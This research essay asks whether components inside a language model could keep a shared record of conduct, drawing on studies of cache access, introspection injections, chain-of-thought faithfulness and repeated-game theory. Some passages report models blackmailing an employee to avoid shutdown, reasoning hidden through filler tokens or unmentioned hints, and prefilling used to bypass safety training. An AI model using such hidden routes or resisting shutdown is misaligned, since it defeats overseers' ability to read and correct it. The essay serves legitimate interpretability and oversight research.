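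Heads also discard much of what they could read. A head in GPT-2 small reduces the stream of 768 numbers at each position to a value of 64 numbers, then takes a weighted average of those values over many positions. The matrices that reduce the stream are fixed during a rollout, so a head can't start reading a detail halfway through that those matrices discard. A record of conduct would have to be in a form that some head had already learned to read during training.

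Some internal representations seem much better suited than others to sharing information across the network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a small set of representations, each linked to a word the model might say, has unusually broad connections to the model's circuits. Most of what the model represents lies outside this set. The set carries coherent content only after the early layers, and near the final layer it gives way to representations tied to the next output. If subagents had a shared record that many parts of the network could use, this set would be a natural place to look for it.

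Even vectors of the same size can differ in usefulness. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed the output of one block of layers into the network's input at the next token, varying only the block. The best source was the seventh of eight blocks in one of the two models they tried and the eighth of ten in the other, while the lowest blocks were clearly worse. The advantage over the final block was small, and each result comes from a single training run. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the final state may be specialised for predicting the next token, which the next step receives anyway.

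### Janus's argument about access to the past

The best-known argument that language models can access their own past states comes from the pseudonymous writer Janus. Janus starts from the fact that information moves up through the residual stream and across positions through the keys and values. The values stored at each layer are large, so in principle they could pass on nearly everything in the stream at that layer.

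Janus then counts the routes. Information that has to go up *n* layers and across *m* positions can make these moves in any order, so the number of routes is

(*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! × *n*!)

In the three-layer model, getting from layer 1's stored entries at step 1 to layer 3 at step 4 takes two moves up and three across, so there are 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10 routes. GPT-3 has far more routes from the bottom layer to the top across a thousand tokens than there are atoms in the visible universe. A later state can therefore receive the same piece of the past in many differently processed versions. Janus concludes that language models can, at least in principle, look back on what they were doing internally at earlier tokens.

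Janus is right on that narrow point. The cache lets a component respond to something that an earlier step computed but did not output as text. The view of a language model as a series of separate events, with only text passing between them, leaves this out.

However, the number of routes is a poor guide to how much information gets through. All of the routes pass through the same limited set of vectors, and none leads from a higher layer to a lower one. Looking back is also more limited here than it would be for a person, because no layer, including the top one, can read the top layer's past output.

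Janus treats what models do with this access as a separate question. Experiments such as *Latent Introspection* (2026) investigate this by planting a concept in a model's cached states and asking the model about it. Access also depends on the relevant entries still being in the cache, which is less certain in very long runs.

### Designs that open a way down

A number of recent designs remove the restriction by feeding high-layer states back into low layers. They differ in what they send down, and therefore in what layer 1 of the three-layer model could read at step 4:

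| Design | What goes back down | What layer 1 could read at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | the chosen token | the text |
| Full-bandwidth transformer (Wang and colleagues) | the top layer's state, combined with the token | the text and the combined result of all three layers |
| LIFT (Tirosh and colleagues) | the 1,024 highest-scoring next tokens with their probabilities | the text and the alternatives that nearly won |
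| Attention Latent Feedback (Xiong and colleagues) | each layer's output separately, plus the top layer's state | the text and what each layer added |
| Continuous chain of thought | the top layer's state, in place of a written token | the combined result, with no token to go with it |

All the feedback designs give layer 1 some information about what layer 3 did. In the earlier example, the LIFT version would indicate that "Sorry" had come a close second, but not which component had raised its probability. Attention Latent Feedback goes furthest, because each layer can read its own output and those of the layers above it from the previous step, weighting each differently. Two components in different layers could then monitor each other directly, which the standard design rules out.

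The developers of these designs want to improve predictions rather than have components monitor one another, and the predictions do improve. Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models and found that feedback helped about as much as 50% more training data. Xiong and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on 17 benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%. With several downward connections added, Tang and Lu's model got every answer right on the odd-or-even task. A two-layer LIFT model trained on at most 16 shuffles tracked 32 shuffles with 96% accuracy.

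These results suggest that the lack of a path from higher layers back to lower ones limits standard models, at least on tasks that need constant updating. Any internal record-keeping between subagents would probably face the same limits.

Tang and Lu calculate that a connection from the top layer to the bottom raises the longest internal path from *L* layers to *kL*, where *k* is the number of tokens. With four tokens, the three-layer model's longest path is 12 layers instead of 3. Wang and colleagues add that a standard model already reaches this depth during generation if one counts paths through the text. The feedback connection lets more information travel along the path, because it carries a whole vector down with each token. It still doesn't give the model a register to overwrite, because the old cache entries stay unchanged.

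Sending more information through vectors may leave less of it in the text. Wang and colleagues found that their models often produced shorter written reasoning. Continuous chain of thought goes further by replacing part of the written reasoning with vectors that go straight back in as input. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) describes two such methods, Coconut and CODI. People reading the output would see less of the reasoning, even though the components would have more information about one another.

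Researchers can add feedback to a model that is already trained. *The Temporal Residual* does so with a few billion tokens of further training. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) studies recirculation, which sends a deep layer's state back to an earlier layer without changing the model's weights.

Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times within one token step. In the basic version, a component on its second run can read what it added on its first run, both at the current step and at earlier ones. A component in a standard transformer can never read any of its own earlier output.

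At least one leading commercial model may already work this way. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI built its Astra model as a looped transformer. Outsiders can't tell what a model's later steps can see of earlier ones unless its developer publishes the design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning and communication their architectures allow.

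## Do trained models use the traces of their earlier computation?

In one sense, trained models clearly use the traces of their earlier computation, because a model that ignored its stored activations couldn't finish a sentence. It is less clear whether later steps use the conclusions and intentions that earlier steps formed, or only the words in the text.

Researchers test whether a model uses traces of its earlier computation by changing its stored activations while leaving the text unchanged. If the model then answers differently, the difference must have come through those activations. Observing the model's output alone can't settle the question, because a later step might have recomputed from the text whatever it seems to have retained.

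Researchers usually make the change by injecting a concept. To get a vector for "bread", for instance, they record the residual stream just before a model replies to "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average of the recordings for many other words. Adding this vector to the stream, at a chosen layer and strength, makes the model more likely to talk about bread.

### A word the model did not choose

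Users of some language models can write the beginning of the model's reply, which is known as prefilling. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey showed Claude an ordinary sentence and asked which word came to mind, prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread", then asked whether Claude had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude typically said it was an accident.

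Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence before the prefilled answer. The text was unchanged, but Claude was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

The full experiment used 50 random sentence-word pairs, several injection strengths, and layers spread throughout the network. The effect appeared only in a limited range of layers and peaked slightly past the halfway point. Injecting the concept about two thirds of the way up, which worked best in two of Lindsey's other tests, did not work here. Injecting it after the prefilled word, at the tokens of the question about that word, did not work either. So "bread" had to be active before the prefilled word appeared, not just when Claude answered.

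Of the nine public Claude models in the study, the two most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. The comparison uses the layer and strength that worked best for each model, so it measures what the models can do in favourable conditions rather than what they usually do.

A model could judge a prefilled word by working out again, from the words alone, how likely it would have been to say "bread", or by looking up what it had been about to say. The first method would give the same answer with or without the injection, so Claude must have drawn on stored activations. It is harder to say whether those activations amounted to an intention. The injected vector comes from moments when a model is about to talk about bread, so it may act as a false record of a plan. But it may also make the sentence seem to be about bread, which would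 make "bread" a reasonable reply.

Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads compare the actual word with the prediction stored just before it, though the study did not locate these heads. Training could have favored them because people often use prefilling to bypass a model's safety training, and a model that can check a reply against its own earlier predictions is harder to fool.

In another, better-known test of Lindsey's, Claude is told that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and is asked whether it detects one and what it is about. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But the injection continues while Claude writes its answer, so success doesn't depend on reading stored activations.

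### Changing only the cache

*Latent Introspection* removes that ambiguity. The researchers injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while it processed a first message and a fixed reply. They then switched the injection off, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". Because the transcript is identical with and without the injection, and the injection is off while the model answers, it can affect the answer only through the keys and values stored during the first turn.

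When they simply asked, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document that set out Janus's argument about routes through the cache and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. These are averages over nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector.

The wording of the prompt mattered in ways that nobody has explained. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked fairly well with no document at all, and it worked best with a page of meaningless filler text. Two larger models reacted differently to the document. The table gives their accuracy on the direct question, averaged over trials with and without an injection, so that guessing would score 50%:

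| Model | No document | Document about access to past states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did worse with the document because it then reported an injected thought in 97% of the trials that had none. All three models carried some usable trace of the injection, but whether they reported it correctly depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

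The researchers also tested whether the cache held information about which concept they had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, in a new order each time, and asked for the number of the injected one. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. With the direct question, the model's answers carried 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, and the best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. With the document, the model picked "programming" correctly 99.7% of the time, "truth" 95.6%, "love" 38.9%, and "bread" and "cats" almost never. It also tended to pick "programming" and "truth" when the researchers had injected something else, so the two highest scores overstate how well it identified those concepts.

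An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes", so the researchers also asked unrelated questions after the same injections. Answers to plain factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers about taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8.0 points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injected thoughts. Some of the "yes" answers may therefore come from the injection disturbing any answer the model is unsure about. But disturbance alone can't explain how the model picks the right number from a shuffled list, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

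Much of the information the network computes about the injection never reaches the text. The researchers converted the residual stream at each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. A sign of the injection first appeared around layer 48. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. At later token steps, information about the detection can reach the layers below layer 48 only through the text. If the last layers keep it out of the text, it never reaches those lower layers, which make up three quarters of the network.

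### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) show that yes-or-no tests can be misleading. They injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with 32 layers. With a strong injection at the bottom of the network, the model appeared to detect the change 97.3% of the time. But the same injection raised the score of "yes" by almost exactly as much when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 over 40 combinations of layer and strength, and the apparent detection was entirely a shift towards "yes".

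They then asked questions that the model couldn't answer correctly just by tending to say "yes". They listed ten sentences, injected a concept into the tokens of one, and asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, it identified the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the injections covered only the sentences, the model must have used their stored keys and values.

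The model succeeded only when the injection was in the lowest layers, and above about layer 10 it did no better than chance. A change in such low layers is much like a change to the input, so finding it may be closer to spotting a strange word in a text than to recalling an earlier conclusion.

Hahami and colleagues also traced how the information travels through the network. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 shifted their attention most towards the altered sentence, in every trial. Heads in layer 2 and below showed no such shift, as expected if what a layer adds is available only to higher layers. The correct answer then formed gradually over roughly the next 15 layers, while the network damped the disturbance from one layer to the next. A change made high in the network leaves too few layers to turn it into an answer.

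Much larger models can report injections higher up, but they are often wrong about the content. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. They named the right concept at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time, respectively. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses had no evident connection to the injected concept and tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words. They also came sooner than the right ones, after about 12 words on average.

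Two of their experiments help to separate the routes. In one, they replaced the model's opening "Ok." with one of the concept words. Without an injection, the models still never claimed to detect a thought, so an odd word in the transcript was not enough to prompt that claim. In the other, they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt. Qwen reported a thought nearly as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle and upper layers. The stored activations were enough for detection, but naming the concept depended largely on the injection continuing to push the model to talk about it.

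The control results are also a reason for some caution. At many layers, the models said "yes" just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen under injection said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the concept readings in *Latent Introspection* show that an injected concept persists in the cache, but not that the model recognises it. The latest version of *Latent Introspection* accepts this point and discusses a study by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who found that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to the text.

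Those are serious objections to calling the behaviour introspection. They matter less for a history in the economic sense, where a party only has to respond to past conduct, not recognise the response as a memory. The inability to identify content is a bigger problem, because a referee can't count claims if it can tell only that something unusual happened.

### How a network can react to a disturbance

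*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in Gemma3-27B that helps explain the blindness. Some features, or recurring patterns of activity, in the upper part of the model push its answer towards "No". The paper calls these features gates. Just above the injected layer, a very large number of other features respond to unusual activity, each in its own preferred direction, and suppress the gates. This weakens the push towards "No", and the model reports a thought.

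When Macar and colleagues reset the leading gates to their no-injection levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Different concepts activate different features in earlier layers, but these features act on the same gates. The yes-or-no answer can therefore be correct without carrying any information about which concept caused it. Other layers mostly handle naming the concept.

No single attention head was critical, and most of the computation took place in layers that process each position separately. The researchers measured the features at the last position of the prompt, so the study is better evidence of how a network reacts to a disturbance than of how it retrieves one from earlier tokens.

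The ability to detect an injected thought seems to be a by-product of training for something else. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, its output reported a thought about as often without an injection as with one. In a second model, whose training stages are public, the ability appeared when the developers trained it to favour the better of two answers, after training it to imitate good answers had not been enough.

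Models may also be capable of more than their default behaviour shows. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. Adding a single trained vector to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. A test that finds no use of past activations is therefore weak evidence that the network can't use them.

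### A trace that waits for a question

In most of these experiments, the question about the past comes straight after the change, but a record of conduct would have to remain unused until it was needed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers some evidence that traces can do this. The researchers injected a concept across the user's whole message, which asked Claude whether it detected a thought. In most trials Claude named the concept when its reply reached the point of identifying the thought, and the injection did not make it say the word any earlier.

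The trace produced correct reports mainly when it lay in the paper's small set of word-linked representations. These accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept vector, but injecting just that part produced nearly as many correct reports as injecting the purest form of the concept. Injecting the rest produced few, even at several times the strength. This strengthens the case for looking for a shared record in that set.

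The researchers also noticed a case in which they had injected nothing. When they made Claude claim to have detected a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant", a word that had already been prominent in its activations while it was reading the question. This is a single example, but it suggests that models may read back their own passing associations as well as injected ones.

### Objections and recoveries

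A record helps bargainers only if someone acts on it, so it matters whether models act on what they detect. In one experiment, they did very little. The workspace researchers first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then prefilled its reply with the option it did not prefer.

Immediately after the prefilled choice, the word "BUT" became prominent among the words that Claude's internal state was disposed to produce. It was much less prominent in the same model before assistant training, and when the prefilled choice matched Claude's preference. Yet Claude argued for the option it had not preferred in 88% of cases and stopped in 11%. It backtracked only once, to say that it had no preferences. When the researchers prefilled a factual error or an obviously wrong account of someone else's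 preference, Claude argued for the prefilled statement only 3% of the time.

We would expect roughly this pattern if one subagent had objected and another had overruled it, but a single network could produce it by computing both that a statement is out of character and that the most natural continuation is to defend it. The pattern also isn't evidence about the internal route, since the prefilled choice is in the text.

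A related result is harder to interpret. When the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence, the concept usually appeared in its activations anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% before assistant training. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. Claude may have detected its own failure to obey, even though that failure didn't show in the copied text. But the researchers point out that the instruction alone might have triggered these words.

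Models do sometimes correct themselves. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday tasks and ideas while continuously injecting an unrelated concept into their activations. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate a probability while being steered toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly sensible explanation.

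Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models did this in fewer than 1% of responses. Without an injection, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. An instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised Llama's restart rate to 31.7%.

Most of this self-correction appears to depend on the text already written. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without any injection. The model tried to correct itself 7–13.5% of the time and nearly always succeeded. Under injection, it tried 2–3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases. The model seems to detect that its earlier text is out of place, and the injection seems to interfere with this.

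The reason the model's writing improves after a correction is less clear. The researchers compared its writing after its own corrections with its writing after an on-topic passage of the same length, under the same injection. The improvement was 2.1 times as large after its own corrections, so having on-topic text to continue from explains only about half of the recovery. Stored activations from the moment of correction might explain some of the rest, but the two kinds of passage also differ in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the activations' effect.

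### Choices that nobody wrote down

Bargainers often need to commit to something without announcing it. Hangman is a simple test of this, because the host has to choose a word, keep it secret and answer every guess consistently. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had language models play the host, and also a patient with an undisclosed illness.

Partway through, they copied the conversation into several branches. In the first, they asked for the secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted all the answers so far. A consistent host would confirm only the word it revealed in the first branch. Standard chat models failed this test regardless of size, as did models with several kinds of added memory.

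Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a host who relies only on the public conversation can't succeed. Suppose the board shows "ca_" and the player guesses T. The host must say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". A reply that depends only on the conversation would be the same in both cases, and so wrong in one of them.

The proof assumes that the secret can vary while the conversation stays the same. It therefore doesn't cover a network that always derives the same word from the same opening, and such a network's stored activations could carry that word from step to step. But a network can't make a random choice that stays entirely hidden, because the randomness in text generation comes from picking tokens, and every token picked becomes part of the text.

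The architecture allows a fixed secret, so the failures are evidence about trained models. The branches share all their text up to the split, so they also share every key and value stored by then. If the cache had held a firm choice of word in a form that later steps could read, each branch could have used it. The models therefore either had not settled on a word or could not retrieve it.

A model can hold an unspoken concept when the prompt tells it which one. In the workspace experiments, Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying out a sentence about a painting, and "orange" showed up clearly in its activations. But that instruction stayed in the text and was available at every later step, whereas a model hosting Hangman has no such reminder of the secret word.

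The standard chat models in the Hangman tests lost any private reasoning between turns. Baldelli and colleagues note that keeping this reasoning is enough, in principle, to solve the problem. Within one rollout, a model normally keeps its chain of thought, so it can write "my word is cat" and look it up later, which again relies on the text. A model seems much more likely to stick to a choice if it has written it down.

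### From the whole model to its parts

These experiments show that later computation can depend on earlier activations when the text is held fixed, but none of them tests whether one part of a network responds to what another part did. The researchers inject a vector into the residual stream, where the contributions of all the lower layers are already added together, and then look mainly at the whole model's output.

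The attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B come closest to one part of a model checking on another, since each head shifted towards the altered sentence. But all 32 heads in the layer shifted this way, which looks more like a general reaction to an unusual vector. The gates in Gemma combine evidence from so many sources that their response could hardly show which source was responsible.

A signal that shows only that something has gone wrong could still be enough for Athey and Miller's scheme with unlimited credit, at least between two traders, but it would not be enough for quotas or chips, which depend on who did what.

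Even the simpler arrangement needs a signal that responds when a subagent goes back on a deal. These experiments insert vectors that the network would not have produced in that context, often at high strength. But a subagent would break a deal through the network's ordinary activity, which need not look unusual, so a detector for foreign vectors could miss it.

A direct test would start with two circuits that push the output in different directions. Researchers would alter the stored trace of the first circuit's activity at earlier steps, keep the text unchanged, and measure whether the second circuit counteracts the first more or less strongly at later steps. They would also have to show that the response depends on which circuit left the trace, since a general disturbance could also change the second circuit's behaviour.

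## Can the written reasoning serve as a shared record of conduct?

The chain of thought is a record that every component, in any layer, can read at every later step. Economists call something that all parties observe a public signal. This signal carries little information, at most about 17 bits per token, and it shows only which tokens the software picked, not which parts of the network made them more likely.

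Written reasoning can discipline a model's internal parts only if the text reflects what they did and later behavior depends on the text. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) distinguish between the link from computation to text and the link from text to answer, and stress that evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Most researchers who study these links want to know whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning, so they test whole models rather than components.

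### What the text leaves out

A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In one widely quoted result, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 reasoning traces from 12 open-weight models and argues that such percentages are not objective properties of a model.

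Whether a model mentions a hint is also a poor test of whether it used the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only in a final check, after reasoning without it. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how a hint affects reasoning that never mentions it. They took 40 exam questions on which a hint made a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from the first sentence of that reasoning, then from the first two sentences, and so on, 100 times from each point.

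The model gave the hinted answer more often as they transplanted more of the reasoning, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The hint's influence was therefore in the text and affected later steps, but no sentence identified its source. A subagent could steer a rollout in the same way without leaving a record that others could use to hold it accountable.

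The text can also state motives that have little effect on the model's decision. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an employee who could have them shut down. Some models wrote that their own survival came first. To test whether such sentences affected the decision, the researchers deleted one, let the model continue, and deleted anything similar that reappeared, until the idea was gone from the whole trace. Removing self-preservation this way took one to four attempts and hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. A component that used the stated motives as a record of what drove the decision would therefore have had an inaccurate record.

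Some computation leaves no readable trace. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that meaningless filler tokens raised the accuracy of several frontier models by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint without doing worse on its main task. A network can therefore work toward a second objective that nobody could find by reading the text, although in this case the researchers had set that objective.

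### How much later steps depend on the text

The injection experiments changed stored activations and kept the text fixed. Studies of written reasoning instead edit the text, and the software then computes new activations for the edited words. These studies therefore measure the combined effect of the words and any computation the network does while processing them.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) has the cleanest design. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through as many as 24 swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. Each later arrangement follows from the one before, so it is easy to see whether the model built on the false entry or returned to the correct arrangement.

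The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the answer implied by the false entry only 16–18% of the time, mostly because they often lost track even without an edit. The 14-billion-parameter versions gave that answer 97–100% of the time. None of the 25 models returned to the true arrangement in more than 6% of cases, even though the starting position and all the swaps were still in the text. Without written steps, the capable models did no better than chance on four or more swaps. This fits the earlier finding that a network's layers limit how many times it can update a hidden running total.

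Models depend much less on the text when they can easily redo the work. Jia and Mu took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, altered one reasoning step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on MMLU, which covers exam questions in many subjects, and 40.9% on the harder reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

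The different kinds of edits made to these datasets don't explain the pattern. Altered numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K. Two people independently labelled 500 of the continuations and agreed in every case on whether the error had carried through. A version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason at length was less easily misled, apparently because it checks its own work.

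Counting past concessions looks more like the box task than like school arithmetic. A model with a fixed number of layers would have difficulty recomputing the count from a long text, so if the count were written down, later steps would probably rely on it, even if it were wrong. In Xin's experiment, a single false entry changed the outcome and the models almost never corrected it, so a subagent that could write one misleading line in the record might benefit from it for the rest of the rollout.

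The position of a sentence matters too. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) took only problems where reasoning had helped, cut off the chain of thought after each sentence, and asked for an immediate answer. Confidence in the final answer typically jumped at a single sentence, near the midpoint on average, and then stayed high while the model went on checking and expressing doubts. The jump came after 13–23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

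They then altered numbers on either side of that point in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before that point, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is a little uneven, because in the second case the model could still read the intact first part. The result still suggests that influence over the later part of a chain of thought may have very little effect on the answer, so a subagent that concedes early in return for influence later may gain little.

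Deleting single sentences gives more mixed results. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 leading models. This changed the answer 74–88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, but only 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4 when it judged whether film reviews were positive. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of arithmetic problems without written steps and 96% with them, so it needed the text as a whole, but deleting any one step changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

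That is less strange than it sounds, since the remaining sentences usually repeat what was in the missing one. The o4-mini figure is harder to believe, because a model should hardly need every sentence to tell that a film review is hostile. I would want to see a replication before relying on it much.

Edits of this kind can overstate or understate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain of thought mostly copies the answer stated in it, so altering a step matters only if it contains that answer. Xin's design largely avoids this problem, because the model still has to write the remaining steps after the edit. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced certain flagged steps with text from unrelated problems, found no loss of accuracy, and concludes that the model ignores those steps. But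 replacing other steps in the same way lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, so the flagged steps differed little from the rest.

Foreign text may also have less effect than text the model would have written itself. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts changed the rate of blackmail very little. The effects were much larger when the researchers instead sampled the model repeatedly until it produced such a sentence itself, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail stopped altogether. This method may also have selected samples in which the model was already less likely to blackmail, though the text before the sentence was the same in each case.

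Some sentences would hardly serve as a record of the subagents' conduct even if every later step read them, because they would have appeared whatever the subagents did. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that when a model rewrites a sentence that carries out a calculation, it usually produces another of the same kind, because the preceding text leaves little choice. Sentences that make plans or recall facts vary more.

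### When nobody can tell who broke the deal

Even if the text is an honest signal and every component responds to it, the components still face what economists call imperfect public monitoring, where everyone sees the same outcome but the outcome only partly reveals the conduct behind it.

Let two components, A and B, each gain 1 per round if both keep a deal and nothing if neither does. If only one breaks the deal, it gains an extra 0.3 in that round at the other's expense. Neither can observe the other directly, but both see a token that is either good or bad. The good token appears with probability 0.9 if both keep the deal and 0.6 if either breaks it.

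Breaking the deal raises the chance of a bad token by 0.3. To cancel a gain of 0.3, a bad token must therefore cost the offender at least 0.3/0.3 = 1 in future gains. But a bad token looks the same whoever caused it, so it has to cost A that much and B that much as well. Even if both always keep the deal, one token in ten is bad. Each component thus loses an average of

0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per round

and the deal yields 0.9 instead of 1.

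Patience doesn't recover the loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future of a deal that yields 0.9 per round is worth

0.9 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 8.1

A and B could agree to use a random draw that both can see, so that each bad token has a 1/8.1 chance, or about 12%, of ending the deal for good. Each of them then loses 1 on average per bad token, which is just enough. Their cooperation lasts about 81 rounds on average and ends even though neither has done anything wrong. With a discount factor of 0.99, it lasts about 890 rounds, but they also care more about distant rounds and still lose a tenth of the value.

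Radner, Myerson and Maskin proved in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (1986) that this kind of loss can persist at every discount factor below 1. In their example, two partners secretly choose how hard to work on a project that either succeeds or fails. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, capped at 1. Each partner gains 1 from a success and loses an amount proportional to the square of their own effort.

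If that cost is 2.8 times the square of the effort, partners who think only of the present round put in about 0.18 each and earn 0.27. They would do best by putting in 0.36 each, which would earn them 0.36, though the project would still fail more than a quarter of the time. No equilibrium of the repeated game gives them an average of more than 0.30. Patient partners can reach 0.30 by putting in 0.5 each, which is more than the best level, and ending cooperation at the first failure. The extra effort prevents false alarms because the project then fails only if someone slacks.

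Radner and colleagues say the loss arises because neither partner can be watched. Each partner must do better after a success than after a failure, so both must sometimes receive more than the average at the same time. The average must therefore stay below the most that the two could share.

### What a third token value changes

Now let there be two kinds of bad token, X and Y, with these probabilities:

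| Conduct | Good token | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A breaks it | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| B breaks it | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A bad token is as likely as before in every row, but its kind, X or Y, is now evidence of which component broke the deal. After X, A owes B favours worth 1, and after Y, B owes A the same. If A breaks the deal, X becomes more likely by 0.3, which cancels the 0.3 A would have gained. The same holds for B and Y. If both keep the deal, X and Y are equally common and the debts cancel on average. The penalty transfers value from one component to the other, whereas with the two-valued token they had to destroy it.

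*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) turned this idea into a general condition. It requires that no deviation by one player produce the same probabilities over public outcomes as a deviation by another. If some patterns of conduct meet this condition and some technical ones, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to any feasible result that leaves each of them better off than they could guarantee alone.

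A stronger version of the condition, called pairwise full rank, is easy to check. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) presents it as a table with one row for each action of each of the two players and one column for each public outcome. Each row gives the outcome probabilities if that player takes that action and everyone else behaves as agreed. If the players have *m* and *n* possible actions, the table must have rank *m* + *n* − 1, meaning it must contain a set of that many rows in which no row can be obtained by adding and scaling the others. The formula subtracts 1 because the row for agreed behavior appears twice, once for each player.

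A and B each have two actions, so the table's rank must be 3. With a two-valued token, the table has only two columns, so its rank can't exceed 2. With X and Y, the rank is 3.

### Why a large vocabulary is not enough
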